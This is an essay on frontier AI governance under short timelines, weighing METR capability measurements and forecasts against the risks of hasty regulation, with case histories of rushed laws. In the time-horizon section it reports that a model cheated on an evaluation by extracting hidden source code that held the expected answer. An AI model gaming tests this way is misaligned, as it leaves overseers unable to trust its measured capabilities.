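# Governing frontier AI under short timelines, and the risk of hasty, flawed controls

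## What are short timelines, and how fast can governments act?

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, orders, company policies and outside checks that limit how developers build, release and use the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of it is recent. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, the first broad law on the subject, in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In late 2026 the United States still had no general federal statute on frontier models, only bills, executive orders and voluntary promises.

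Many AI researchers and developers have "short timelines", meaning they expect AI that can do most human research or office work to arrive within a few years. A major law usually takes longer than that to write and apply. If these forecasts are right, governments may act too late to matter, or they may hurry and get stuck with rules that miss the danger. Weighing these risks requires some idea of how fast the technology is advancing, how well anyone can measure that, and how fast governments can act.

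### Models, tests and controls

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems built on them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines it by capability and sets no threshold for size or training compute, because the boundary shifts as the technology and its uses change. That definition works as a description, but a law needs a trigger threshold, which is the measured level of computing power or capability at which a rule starts to apply to a model.

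A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things such as finding software flaws. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, ran one on Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released the model in September. Anthropic gave the testers access over ten business days, and they used five tasks, including an AI engineering contest and a set of conceptual reasoning exercises. They wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. They did not try to establish whether it was well aligned or had crossed a threshold in the company's own policies, so the result does not show that the model is safe in general.

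A control is any rule, order or procedure by which a government or company limits the building, release or use of a model. For example, a statute might require an outside review of every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. This control misses the danger it was meant to catch if a smaller, better-trained model turns out to be good at hacking. It blocks something harmless if it also delays a very large weather-forecasting model. Nobody can apply it as written if there are no competent reviewers, and nobody can correct it quickly if the threshold is in the statute itself, because only the legislature can change it. Any one of these faults makes a control flawed. The last can go unnoticed for years because it has no effect until the rule needs correcting.

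### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Dates for advanced AI run from 2027 to around 2050, and a good part of that spread comes from people forecasting different events.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in the scenario's fast-takeoff version, by late 2026 AI systems can complete software tasks that take a person months, and by the end of 2027 they can complete tasks that take more than a year. The group has since revised its forecasts. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, listed August 2028 as the date for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general one. The weak version has to pass a handful of tests, including chatting like a human and playing an old video game. The full version also has to assemble a model car.

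The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, reports much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median year of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Those years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. The definition is also very demanding, since AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

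Companies also set targets, which show what they intend to do rather than how likely they are to succeed. OpenAI, for example, aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

A person could accept nearly all of these at once. AI might automate most coding in 2027, pass the weaker Metaculus tests in 2028, and still not outdo the best judges, accountants and diplomats until 2050. As most people use the phrase, "short timelines" covers research and office work in general, so rapid progress in software is only partial evidence for them. But a government need not wait for AI that can do all that work. A model that can break into a hospital's computers needs some control, whether or not it can also do most office work.

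### The time horizon and its doubling

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. Testers time skilled people on a large set of software tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve falls as tasks get longer, so the 80% horizon is shorter.

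*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are about four months, the figure given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

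METR has repeatedly cautioned against relying too heavily on its time-horizon estimates. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) stressed that the horizon is the amount of human labour an AI can replace with a 50% chance of success, not the length of time it can work alone. When models do solve a task, they are usually much faster than people. The estimates are also very imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the interval for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving METR with little evidence for an upper limit. By June, cheating had become a further problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the testers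 treated cheating. For example, the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed a task's expected answer.

Other objections concern what the tasks leave out. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a computer can score all of them automatically, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, and he regards unreliability as the central weakness of these systems.

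These objections matter more because performance on real work so far seems to lag far behind the chart. Naam analyses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and broken tools. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026, was four hours. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. That doesn't explain the whole gap, which is more than tenfold at both companies.

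Still, performance on real work is improving too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Success varied widely by task. Agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. So benchmarks probably overstate what models can do today, and by more on some tasks than others, but this is consistent with rapid improvement.

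### METR's reports of November 2026

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, argued after the November midterm elections that growing evidence points to full automation of AI research as soon as 2027. He cited a METR report from the week before, almost certainly *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

METR's staff spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster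 growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in the research.

That 80% is the most important number in the report and the hardest to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who read the causes differently and find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The cause matters for forecasting because a speed-up that comes from AI can feed on itself, while one that comes from money lasts only as long as the money keeps growing. METR also conceded that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow.

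Doubled speed is still far from full automation. Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though the pace could rise further. Predicting that AI will be able to fully improve itself in 2027 requires extrapolating from current progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and estimates that it will take less than a year, but he calls the extrapolation naive.

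In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates two claims that people tend to conflate: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The METR report moved him strongly towards the first claim but only moderately towards the second, because researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a shortage of computing power could still hold back progress. A legislature needs the first claim to know when its rules must be ready, and the second to guess how long they will fit the technology.

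Two weeks later, METR published a second report, this time on public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to the test set. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Yet the staff placed newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgement is improving too, though apparently more slowly than other capabilities. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

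### The speeds side by side

On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking by a company that tests models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead on 7 September 2026. By 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 led. One change doesn't establish an average, but it shows that the lead can change within about three weeks. Models finish training at a similar pace inside the companies. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models, of which one finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

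Governments can act quickly when they use powers they already have. Lorna Enow recounts in *The 30-Day problem* that a Pentagon directive of January 2026 required the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A presidential order of June 2026 set agencies a 60-day deadline. Rules that bind people outside government take far longer. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, studied sixteen federal rules in 2009 and found that agencies took about four years on average to finish one, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. The sample is small and old, so four years is a rough guide.

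| Event | Time | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of leading model, September 2026 | about 3 weeks | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pentagon deadline for using a new model | 30 days | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Deadline in the June 2026 executive order | 60 days | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Phase-in of the draft SAFE AI Act, a US bill | 18 months | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Average US federal rulemaking in the 2009 study | about 4 years | 12 | 6.9 |
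| EU AI Act, from proposal (April 2021) to high-risk duties (December 2027, after a postponement) | 6 years 8 months | 20 | 11.4 |

The rows list actions that differ in reach and difficulty. An order to agencies binds the government's own staff, while a federal rule has to go through public comment and may have to survive a lawsuit. The 18 months in the SAFE AI Act would start only after Congress passed it.

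The two right-hand columns come from the formula 2^(*t*/*d*), the factor by which the horizon grows in *t* months if it doubles every *d* months. Eighteen months at four months per doubling is 4.5 doublings, a factor of about 23. At seven months per doubling, it is 2.6 doublings, a factor of about 6. So the best models might handle tasks 6 to 23 times as long at the end of an 18-month phase-in as at the start.

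How long that is depends on the starting point. From the benchmark's four hours at 80% success, the range is roughly 24 to 90 hours of human work. From Naam's sixteen minutes of real work at OpenAI, it is about an hour and a half to six hours. The choice between the two starting points makes a fifteenfold difference and the choice of doubling time only a fourfold one, which suggests that the public argument over whether the horizon doubles in four months or seven has been about the smaller uncertainty. (Naam would object to the sixteen-minute version as well, since he finds that real-task horizons grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.)

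A 23-fold increase in time horizon does not mean 23 times the danger. Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (William Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Danger also depends on things the horizon does not measure, such as who has the model, what safeguards surround it and how well the targets defend themselves. It also may not grow smoothly. If a certain kind of break-in takes a skilled person ten hours, going from eight hours to twelve may matter more than all the growth after it. The danger of a given harm could therefore stay almost the same or grow far more than 23-fold.

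### Too late and too early

Scholars of law and technology call the lag of law behind invention the "pacing problem", a term in the subtitle of a 2011 book co-edited by Gary Marchant. This differs from "pacing" in the AI debate, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, applies the idea to AI in *The closing window for AI governance*, arguing that regulation takes years while the technology changes in months. The obvious remedy is to legislate sooner or faster.

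Acting faster may not help, because of a dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody yet knows which effects will call for change. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and change is slow and costly. Acting faster addresses the pacing problem but doesn't help governments foresee a technology's effects. CFG sees both problems in the EU AI Act. It says the Act took over three years to pass while the technology advanced, and that the law also risks being premature, since it could commit institutions to a path that AI does not follow and will be hard to amend.

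Short timelines bring the two stages closer together. Even people with privileged access learn things late. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its AI was yet fitting two years of progress into one, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months after the date it concerned, which is about one doubling on the faster estimate. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the company's public report understated the acceleration, so a regulator working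 from public documents would have had less information.

Meanwhile, the second stage is approaching. Customers are rebuilding their work around the models, investors are buying shares, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it run. Enow is right that slow deliberation often reveals risks that a rushed process overlooks, but her argument holds only if the technology hasn't changed much by the time the discussion ends. Collingridge advised decision-makers to favour choices whose errors they could find quickly and undo easily, since he did not think better prediction would solve the dilemma.

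## Why might time pressure produce bad controls?

Collingridge's advice to favour choices that are easy to undo assumes that somebody has time to compare the choices. A common worry in AI policy is that governments will instead do little for years and then a great deal in the week after something frightening happens. As an argument, it has five premises:

1. Legislatures and agencies are slow, so when an alarming event involving AI occurs, no suitable rule is in force.
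2. The event creates a demand for action within days.
3. Officials respond with whatever legal power they already have, knowing little about the problem and consulting few people.
4. A control made in this way is likely to miss real dangers and to block harmless uses.
5. The control then stays in place after people know its faults.

Short timelines strengthen the first premise, and probably the second, since faster progress means more occasions for alarm in the time it takes to pass one law. They don't obviously affect whether a bad rule persists, though they do affect how much its persistence matters. The conclusion also requires every premise to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all of them together about a 33% chance, which is high enough to plan for but well short of a confident forecast.

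The worry about haste is different from the claim that regulation itself does harm. *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, opens by saying that government regulation can be the death knell for success in many industries. It also suggests that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the kind of rules his own company can afford. A carefully prepared law would satisfy someone who worries only about haste, but not someone who objects to regulation itself.

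### Too late and too early again

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, is probably the best-known statement of the argument. The company wrote that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation that hampers progress" and fails to prevent the risks. It urged governments to act within eighteen months, citing among other evidence a test of real-world coding problems on which the best score had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year. Anthropic also feared that people would associate necessary safety rules with burdensome or illogical ones. If that happened, a flawed control would make it harder to pass better ones later.

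The eighteen months ran out at the end of April 2026 without a general federal law. In June the government used export-control powers against an Anthropic model. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes two policy analysts, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who called the action "arbitrary" and "unexplained". This looks much like what Anthropic had predicted. But it is a single episode, and Anthropic, which lobbies for one kind of rule, had an interest in predicting that the alternative would be worse.

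Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, worried about acting too early. Holden Karnofsky argued that "premature regulation" could be "ill-conceived and obstruct progress" because the main risks were so poorly understood. To regulate AI help with biological weapons, for instance, officials would want to know which steps of production a model speeds up, for whom and by how much. There may be no solid answers until models that pose the danger exist. (Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

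Anthropic and Karnofsky agree that rules go wrong when lawmakers write them before they know enough and then can't easily change them, though Anthropic's warning is a reason to legislate sooner and Karnofsky's is a reason to be careful about doing so. An emergency makes the problem worse by leaving lawmakers only days to learn.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 there was a high risk that early legislation would create pointless requirements while missing the most important dangers, so Anthropic at first supported disclosure rules. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify mandatory outside testing, with a government power to block releases, and he worries that official action is at least a year behind the technology. He would limit the blocking power to four named risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary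 decisions.

### From alarm to demand

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives the usual explanation of how one event can turn into a general demand for action. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. After a memorable event, people with little information of their own adopt what others seem to believe, and some who have doubts go along to avoid disapproval. As more people voice the belief, examples come to mind more easily, so it seems more plausible, and still more people voice it. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and they call the people who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs". These can be activists, companies or officials, with selfish or generous motives.

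Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's records system. Few legislators could tell whether to blame the model, the hospital's old software or the person who instructed the agent. Many would follow whoever sounded sure. A legislator who suspected the old software might keep quiet, because saying so just after the shutdown would sound like making excuses for an AI company. Congress could then pass a rule about models that did nothing about the same software in other hospitals.

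Kuran and Sunstein stress that cascades can also do good by overcoming indifference to a neglected problem. But a cascade can fail to start. If the first reports describe a danger as minor, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish, and the public hears little more about it. So the same theory may help explain why there is no rule before the event. Kuran and Sunstein also link cascades to very uneven priorities. They cite American safety rules that cost about $100,000 for each life saved and others that cost more than $10 million, although they note that some people doubt such figures.

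People can push hard for action without panicking. Posner and Vermeule (2004), two law professors writing about security measures and civil liberties, suggest that mainstream support for such measures may come from people simply recalculating the harm they expect. When an event that most people thought unlikely happens, it is evidence that they underestimated the danger. After a first serious AI incident, a reasonable person would want more control than before.

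Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, observes that frightened people want the government to "do something", but few have a definite idea of what. That leaves room for symbolic measures, which look like a response but barely affect the danger. An AI example would be a ban on one notorious model while equally capable rivals remain legal. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, in which responses ranged from cosmetic cover for inaction to tighter standards and reorganised institutions.

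### Plans on the shelf

According to Robert Higgs, an economist and critic of big government, officials in a crisis draw on three kinds of ideas. Some are plans the government already had but could not get past its opponents. He says the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, was mostly a collection of provisions that the Department of Justice had long wanted. Other ideas come from interest groups, and a few are new. In normal times, the groups behind these proposals block one another, but in an emergency each drops its objections to the others' measures in return for getting its own.

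Higgs argues that at such moments the decisive advantage lies with the president and the few people who can reach him. Raymond Moley, an adviser to Franklin Roosevelt, spent hours each afternoon in 1933 receiving people he called "panacea artists". Today, the people with access would probably include the heads of AI companies, because few others know the models well. They would bring real knowledge, but they would also have a stake in what the rule covers.

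In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, the legal scholar Roberta Romano describes a similar pattern in American financial law. Legislators under political pressure to act quickly adopt "off-the-rack solutions" and leave much of the rest to agencies.

These accounts suggest that officials in an emergency may adopt a plan somebody has already spent years on, rather than invent a rule overnight. Only the decision to use the plan is then hasty, and the errors come from a poor fit between an old plan and a new problem. Export controls, for instance, exist to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, so they are a clumsy way to decide whether an American hospital can safely use a model. If this is right, the quality of an emergency control depends heavily on what people drafted before the emergency, which is a reason to draft good rules early even if no legislature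 will pass them yet.

### Do hasty controls persist?

The best-known argument that emergency controls outlast the emergency is the ratchet thesis, which Higgs used in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) to explain the growth of the American federal government. He argued that the size, scope and power of government rise during a crisis and fall afterwards, but not all the way to the level they would have reached without it. Some emergency agencies survive under new names, some laws stay in force, and courts treat wartime or crisis rulings as precedents. In his account, the ratchet works only where most people see government as the first place to turn in an emergency.

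Higgs's thesis is about the total size of government, whereas the argument from haste is about particular rules. Congress could repeal every emergency rule on AI and still leave behind a larger bureaucracy, or keep one bad rule for decades without government growing. So even if Higgs is right, the argument that hasty rules get locked in needs support specific to those rules.

Two mechanisms may help explain why hasty, flawed controls could persist. Kuran and Sunstein argue that a policy can outlast the evidence for it because people who come to doubt it would only make themselves unpopular by speaking up alone. Karnofsky argues that each change to a law means a new political battle, and that taking powers away from an agency may require one too.

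Others doubt that this tendency exists. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) object that the ratchet theory gives no mechanism that would let emergency powers grow but stop them from shrinking. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the Columbia law professor John Coffee (2012) argues that financial reforms tend to weaken over time. He describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve" in which Congress passes a reform after a crash, agencies carry it out half-heartedly, and industry gradually wears it down. He thinks this process usually removes a law's flaws quickly. Coffee (2018) later reported that many reforms in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed after the 2008 crash, had not been implemented or had been partly repealed. Europe had moved more slowly and showed no such cycle. This is only one comparison between political systems that differ in many ways, but it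 hints that laws passed quickly may be easier to remove.

I expect this kind of erosion to remove some faults more than others. Companies with money and lawyers will oppose a rule that blocks harmless products, but a rule that misses a danger may have no opponents, because the people it fails to protect don't yet know they are at risk. Coffee calls the prevention of systemic risk "a political orphan", since even the groups that normally speak for investors may side with industry on it. If AI follows the same pattern, lobbying would fix the faults that bother companies and leave the gaps in protection.

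Short timelines also change how long a control must last to count as persistent. Two years is brief by the standards of financial law, but if the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold over those two years. A flawed control could be in force for the whole period in which it mattered and still seem temporary in retrospect.

### Haste inside companies

Companies face deadlines too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. One person involved said testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 release, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That could be true of tests a computer can score, but it is less reassuring about dangers that testers find only by exploring a model for a while.

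The pressure here comes mainly from rivals and can arise without public alarm. CFG warns that competition among companies and countries rewards rapid deployment over robust safety measures. The result can resemble a hasty law, in that the examination covers what is easy to check by the launch date.

Testing practice since then has been mixed. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, which was more than some o3 testers had but far less than the reported six months for GPT-4. The comparison spans different companies and kinds of test, so it can't establish a trend. METR's separate study of Anthropic's internal data, which wasn't a check before a particular launch, is a clearer change. Amodei, whose company would have to comply, now wants the law to require outside testing. A company that took its time would lose less ground to rivals if they had to meet the same requirement.

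Companies have an advantage over legislatures because they can rewrite a policy whenever they like, but they don't always use it. In December 2024, Karnofsky found few public revisions to company safety policies, even though their authors had described them as early drafts. The same freedom also lets companies weaken their rules.

### Compared with what?

The most serious reply to the argument against acting in haste is that a crisis may be the only time a law can pass. Coffee explains this for investors, who are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while the financial industry is small and well funded, so in ordinary years the industry wins. A crisis encourages ambitious politicians to take on the work of organising everyone else. People who might suffer from an AI accident are at least as scattered as investors. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make the broader point in *Emergencies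 and political change* that good can come from political upheaval. If they are right, the realistic alternative to a hasty control is often no control, and a critic has to show that the hasty one is worse than that. It could easily be worse if the danger is minor, but this is much harder to show if the danger is catastrophic.

Laws written slowly also have flaws, as CFG's criticism of the EU AI Act suggests. A list of mistakes in hasty laws is therefore little evidence that haste caused them, unless it is compared with a similar list for slowly written laws.

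Even if hasty laws contain more mistakes, haste might not be the cause. Hard problems produce both emergencies and errors, so a rule on a hard problem could go wrong however long lawmakers took. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, comes closest to a systematic comparison. She finds that financial statutes passed after crises contain significantly more regulation than other financial statutes, and that more regulation follows them, although one of the three crises had a considerably smaller effect. But she measures how constraining and complex the rules are, not how many mistakes they contain, and a severe crisis might well call for more rules. Better evidence would compare fast and slow responses to similarly difficult problems, or look for errors that extra time would clearly have caught, such as a definition that any affected company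 could have corrected in a week of public comment.

Finally, an imperfect rule can help governments learn. Karnofsky worries about premature regulation, but he thinks trying out imperfect practices may be the fastest way to gather the data for better ones. He suggests laws that make companies publish their safety practices and submit to audits, and public institutes with skilled staff but limited powers. This seems right to me for controls such as a duty to report incidents, which produces information that can expose the rule's own faults. It seems wrong for controls such as bans, which produce much less information because nobody sees what would have happened without them.

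Few people dispute that legislatures are slow or that frightening events create demand for action. The record of each case can settle whether officials then use the most readily available power and consult almost nobody. The premises that most need evidence are that controls made in days are flawed more often than slower controls on equally hard problems, and that the flaws last long enough to matter.

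## What happened to laws made in haste?

Most of the evidence about haste comes from case histories, and people tend to write these about laws that went wrong, so the cases below are no guide to how often hasty laws fail. They can still show what kinds of mistakes legislators made in a hurry, how long those mistakes lasted and who eventually fixed them.

### Drugs, 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the American drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices, but his bill had stalled. In July 1962 the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. President Kennedy signed the drug amendments in October, less than three months after the Post's report.

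A 1938 law already required companies to show that a drug was safe, and Kelsey had used it to hold up thalidomide. The amendments made her job easier by ending a rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. But their main new requirement, proof that a drug worked, had little to do with thalidomide. It came from an older plan that Kefauver's allies used the alarm over thalidomide to advance.

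The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 drug amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). His model, fitted to the years before 1962, predicted that companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year without the amendments. They actually introduced about 16. Peltzman blamed the amendments for the whole gap. After subtracting what patients saved by not buying useless drugs, he put the loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

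Critics disputed Peltzman's estimates of both the benefit and the cost. His estimate of the benefit assumed that doctors learned from experience which drugs didn't work and stopped prescribing them. But by 1984, an FDA review of products it had approved between 1938 and 1962 had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective, so a great many useless drugs had stayed on sale. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had no comparable rule requiring proof of effectiveness. The number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. Something besides the amendments was slowing drug discovery in both countries, though the larger American fall suggests that the amendments contributed too.

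Congress kept the requirement. Thirty years later, in 1992, it addressed some of the delay by letting the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency created a faster route for drugs against serious diseases. Congress rushed only the last three months of work on this law, and the central rule seems to have lasted because it was useful.

### Dogs, 1991

In the spring of 1991, British newspapers were full of reports of dog attacks on adults and children. Kenneth Baker, the Home Secretary, responded with a bill banning pit bull terriers and three other types. On 10 June the government proposed a special timetable for the bill (Hansard, 1991). According to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), this gave the Commons until 10 p.m. to debate the bill's principles, until 3 a.m. for amendments and until 4 a.m. to finish. The bill became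 law in late July.

The Home Office had held a consultation the year before Baker acted, and he told the committee that every body he saw agreed on eliminating pit bulls bred for fighting. But the Act banned dogs of a "type", and owners went to court to argue that their dogs did not belong to it. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, blamed poor drafting, while Baker blamed a later Parliament for giving owners a reason to litigate by softening the rule that courts must order banned dogs destroyed.

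Regulating dogs by breed was a flaw that better drafting would not have fixed. A committee of MPs concluded in 2018 that the authorities were putting down hundreds of harmless dogs a year, while most serious incidents involved legal dogs (Cockburn, 2018, *Hundreds of dogs killed unnecessarily every year*). An MP later said that legal breeds accounted for 80% of the Metropolitan Police's cases of dogs dangerously out of control in 2015–16 (Parallel Parliament, 2019, *Dangerous Dogs Debate*). If banned types made up the other 20%, they were probably heavily over-represented, since few people owned them. The ban may therefore have addressed a real danger without preventing most of the harm.

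Parliament fixed one kind of fault in the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 much faster than the other. In 1997, after six years, it allowed courts to spare harmless dogs. But the offence of letting a dog get dangerously out of control still did not cover attacks inside the owner's home. MPs were considering draft laws to close that gap when they published *MPs urge further government action to stop dog attacks* (2013), and the change took effect in 2014, almost 23 years after the Act. The breed list remains, and the government added the XL Bully to it in 2023. A backbench bill, the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 (Amendment) Bill* (2025), would make ministers consult the public and publish three years of fatality figures before adding more breeds.

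A slower timetable might not have helped. The breed list and the gap both survived even though the Lords, unlike the Commons, seem to have considered the bill at the usual intervals, according to an appendix to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's report.

### What the Lords committee found

The committee also asked witnesses whether fast-tracking leads to bad law. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, claimed that rushed legislation is "invariably bad". When the committee asked for examples, the society's witness could not name any fast-tracked law, apart from the Dangerous Dogs Act, that had turned out redundant or unworkable.

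The committee had listed more than 30 fast-tracked bills from the previous 20 years, and the law professor David Miers put them at under 5% of all bills. Many made small corrections. For example, a 1990 bill relieved the owners of holiday caravans of a local tax that an earlier Act had imposed on them by accident. Because the count includes bills like these, a low failure rate is weak evidence of how hurried laws on hard subjects turn out. Miers also told the committee that there was remarkably little academic work on emergency bills, so some failures may have gone unrecorded.

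The committee's own evidence included at least one more candidate. Parliament took two days to pass a terrorism Act after the Omagh bombing of August 1998. The Act allowed courts to convict people of belonging to a banned organisation partly on a senior police officer's opinion. Ten years later, the chief prosecutors for England and Wales and for Northern Ireland knew of no case that had relied on that provision.

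Other witnesses defended particular hasty laws. In February 2008, Parliament took three days to let the government nationalise Northern Rock, a failing bank. Ministers argued that a longer debate could have set off another run. This was an unusually good reason for speed, because depositors could withdraw their money during the debate. Even the Law Society praised an Act on anonymous witnesses in court, passed the same year, about six weeks after the ruling that prompted it. The society thought its own comments had improved the text.

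According to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010), the government accepted the committee's recommendation that ministers explain in writing why a bill needs to be fast-tracked. The government has not always kept this promise. In a speech on a later bill, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a committee member complained that ministers had left two of the committee's fourteen questions unanswered.

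### Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the usual American example of a hasty law. Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. The House passed a bill in April 2002, but the Senate acted only in July, after a larger fraud came to light at the telecoms company WorldCom. President Bush signed the Act on 30 July.

Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, traced four of the act's rules through the congressional debates. These rules required fully independent audit committees on company boards, restricted the consulting work auditors could do for their clients, banned company loans to executives and made executives certify the accounts. The House debated its bill for one day, and the Senate debated its own for a week. No one in the House debate mentioned audit committees or loans. The Senate adopted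 the loan ban as an amendment without discussing it, although both chambers' bills had previously required only that such loans be disclosed.

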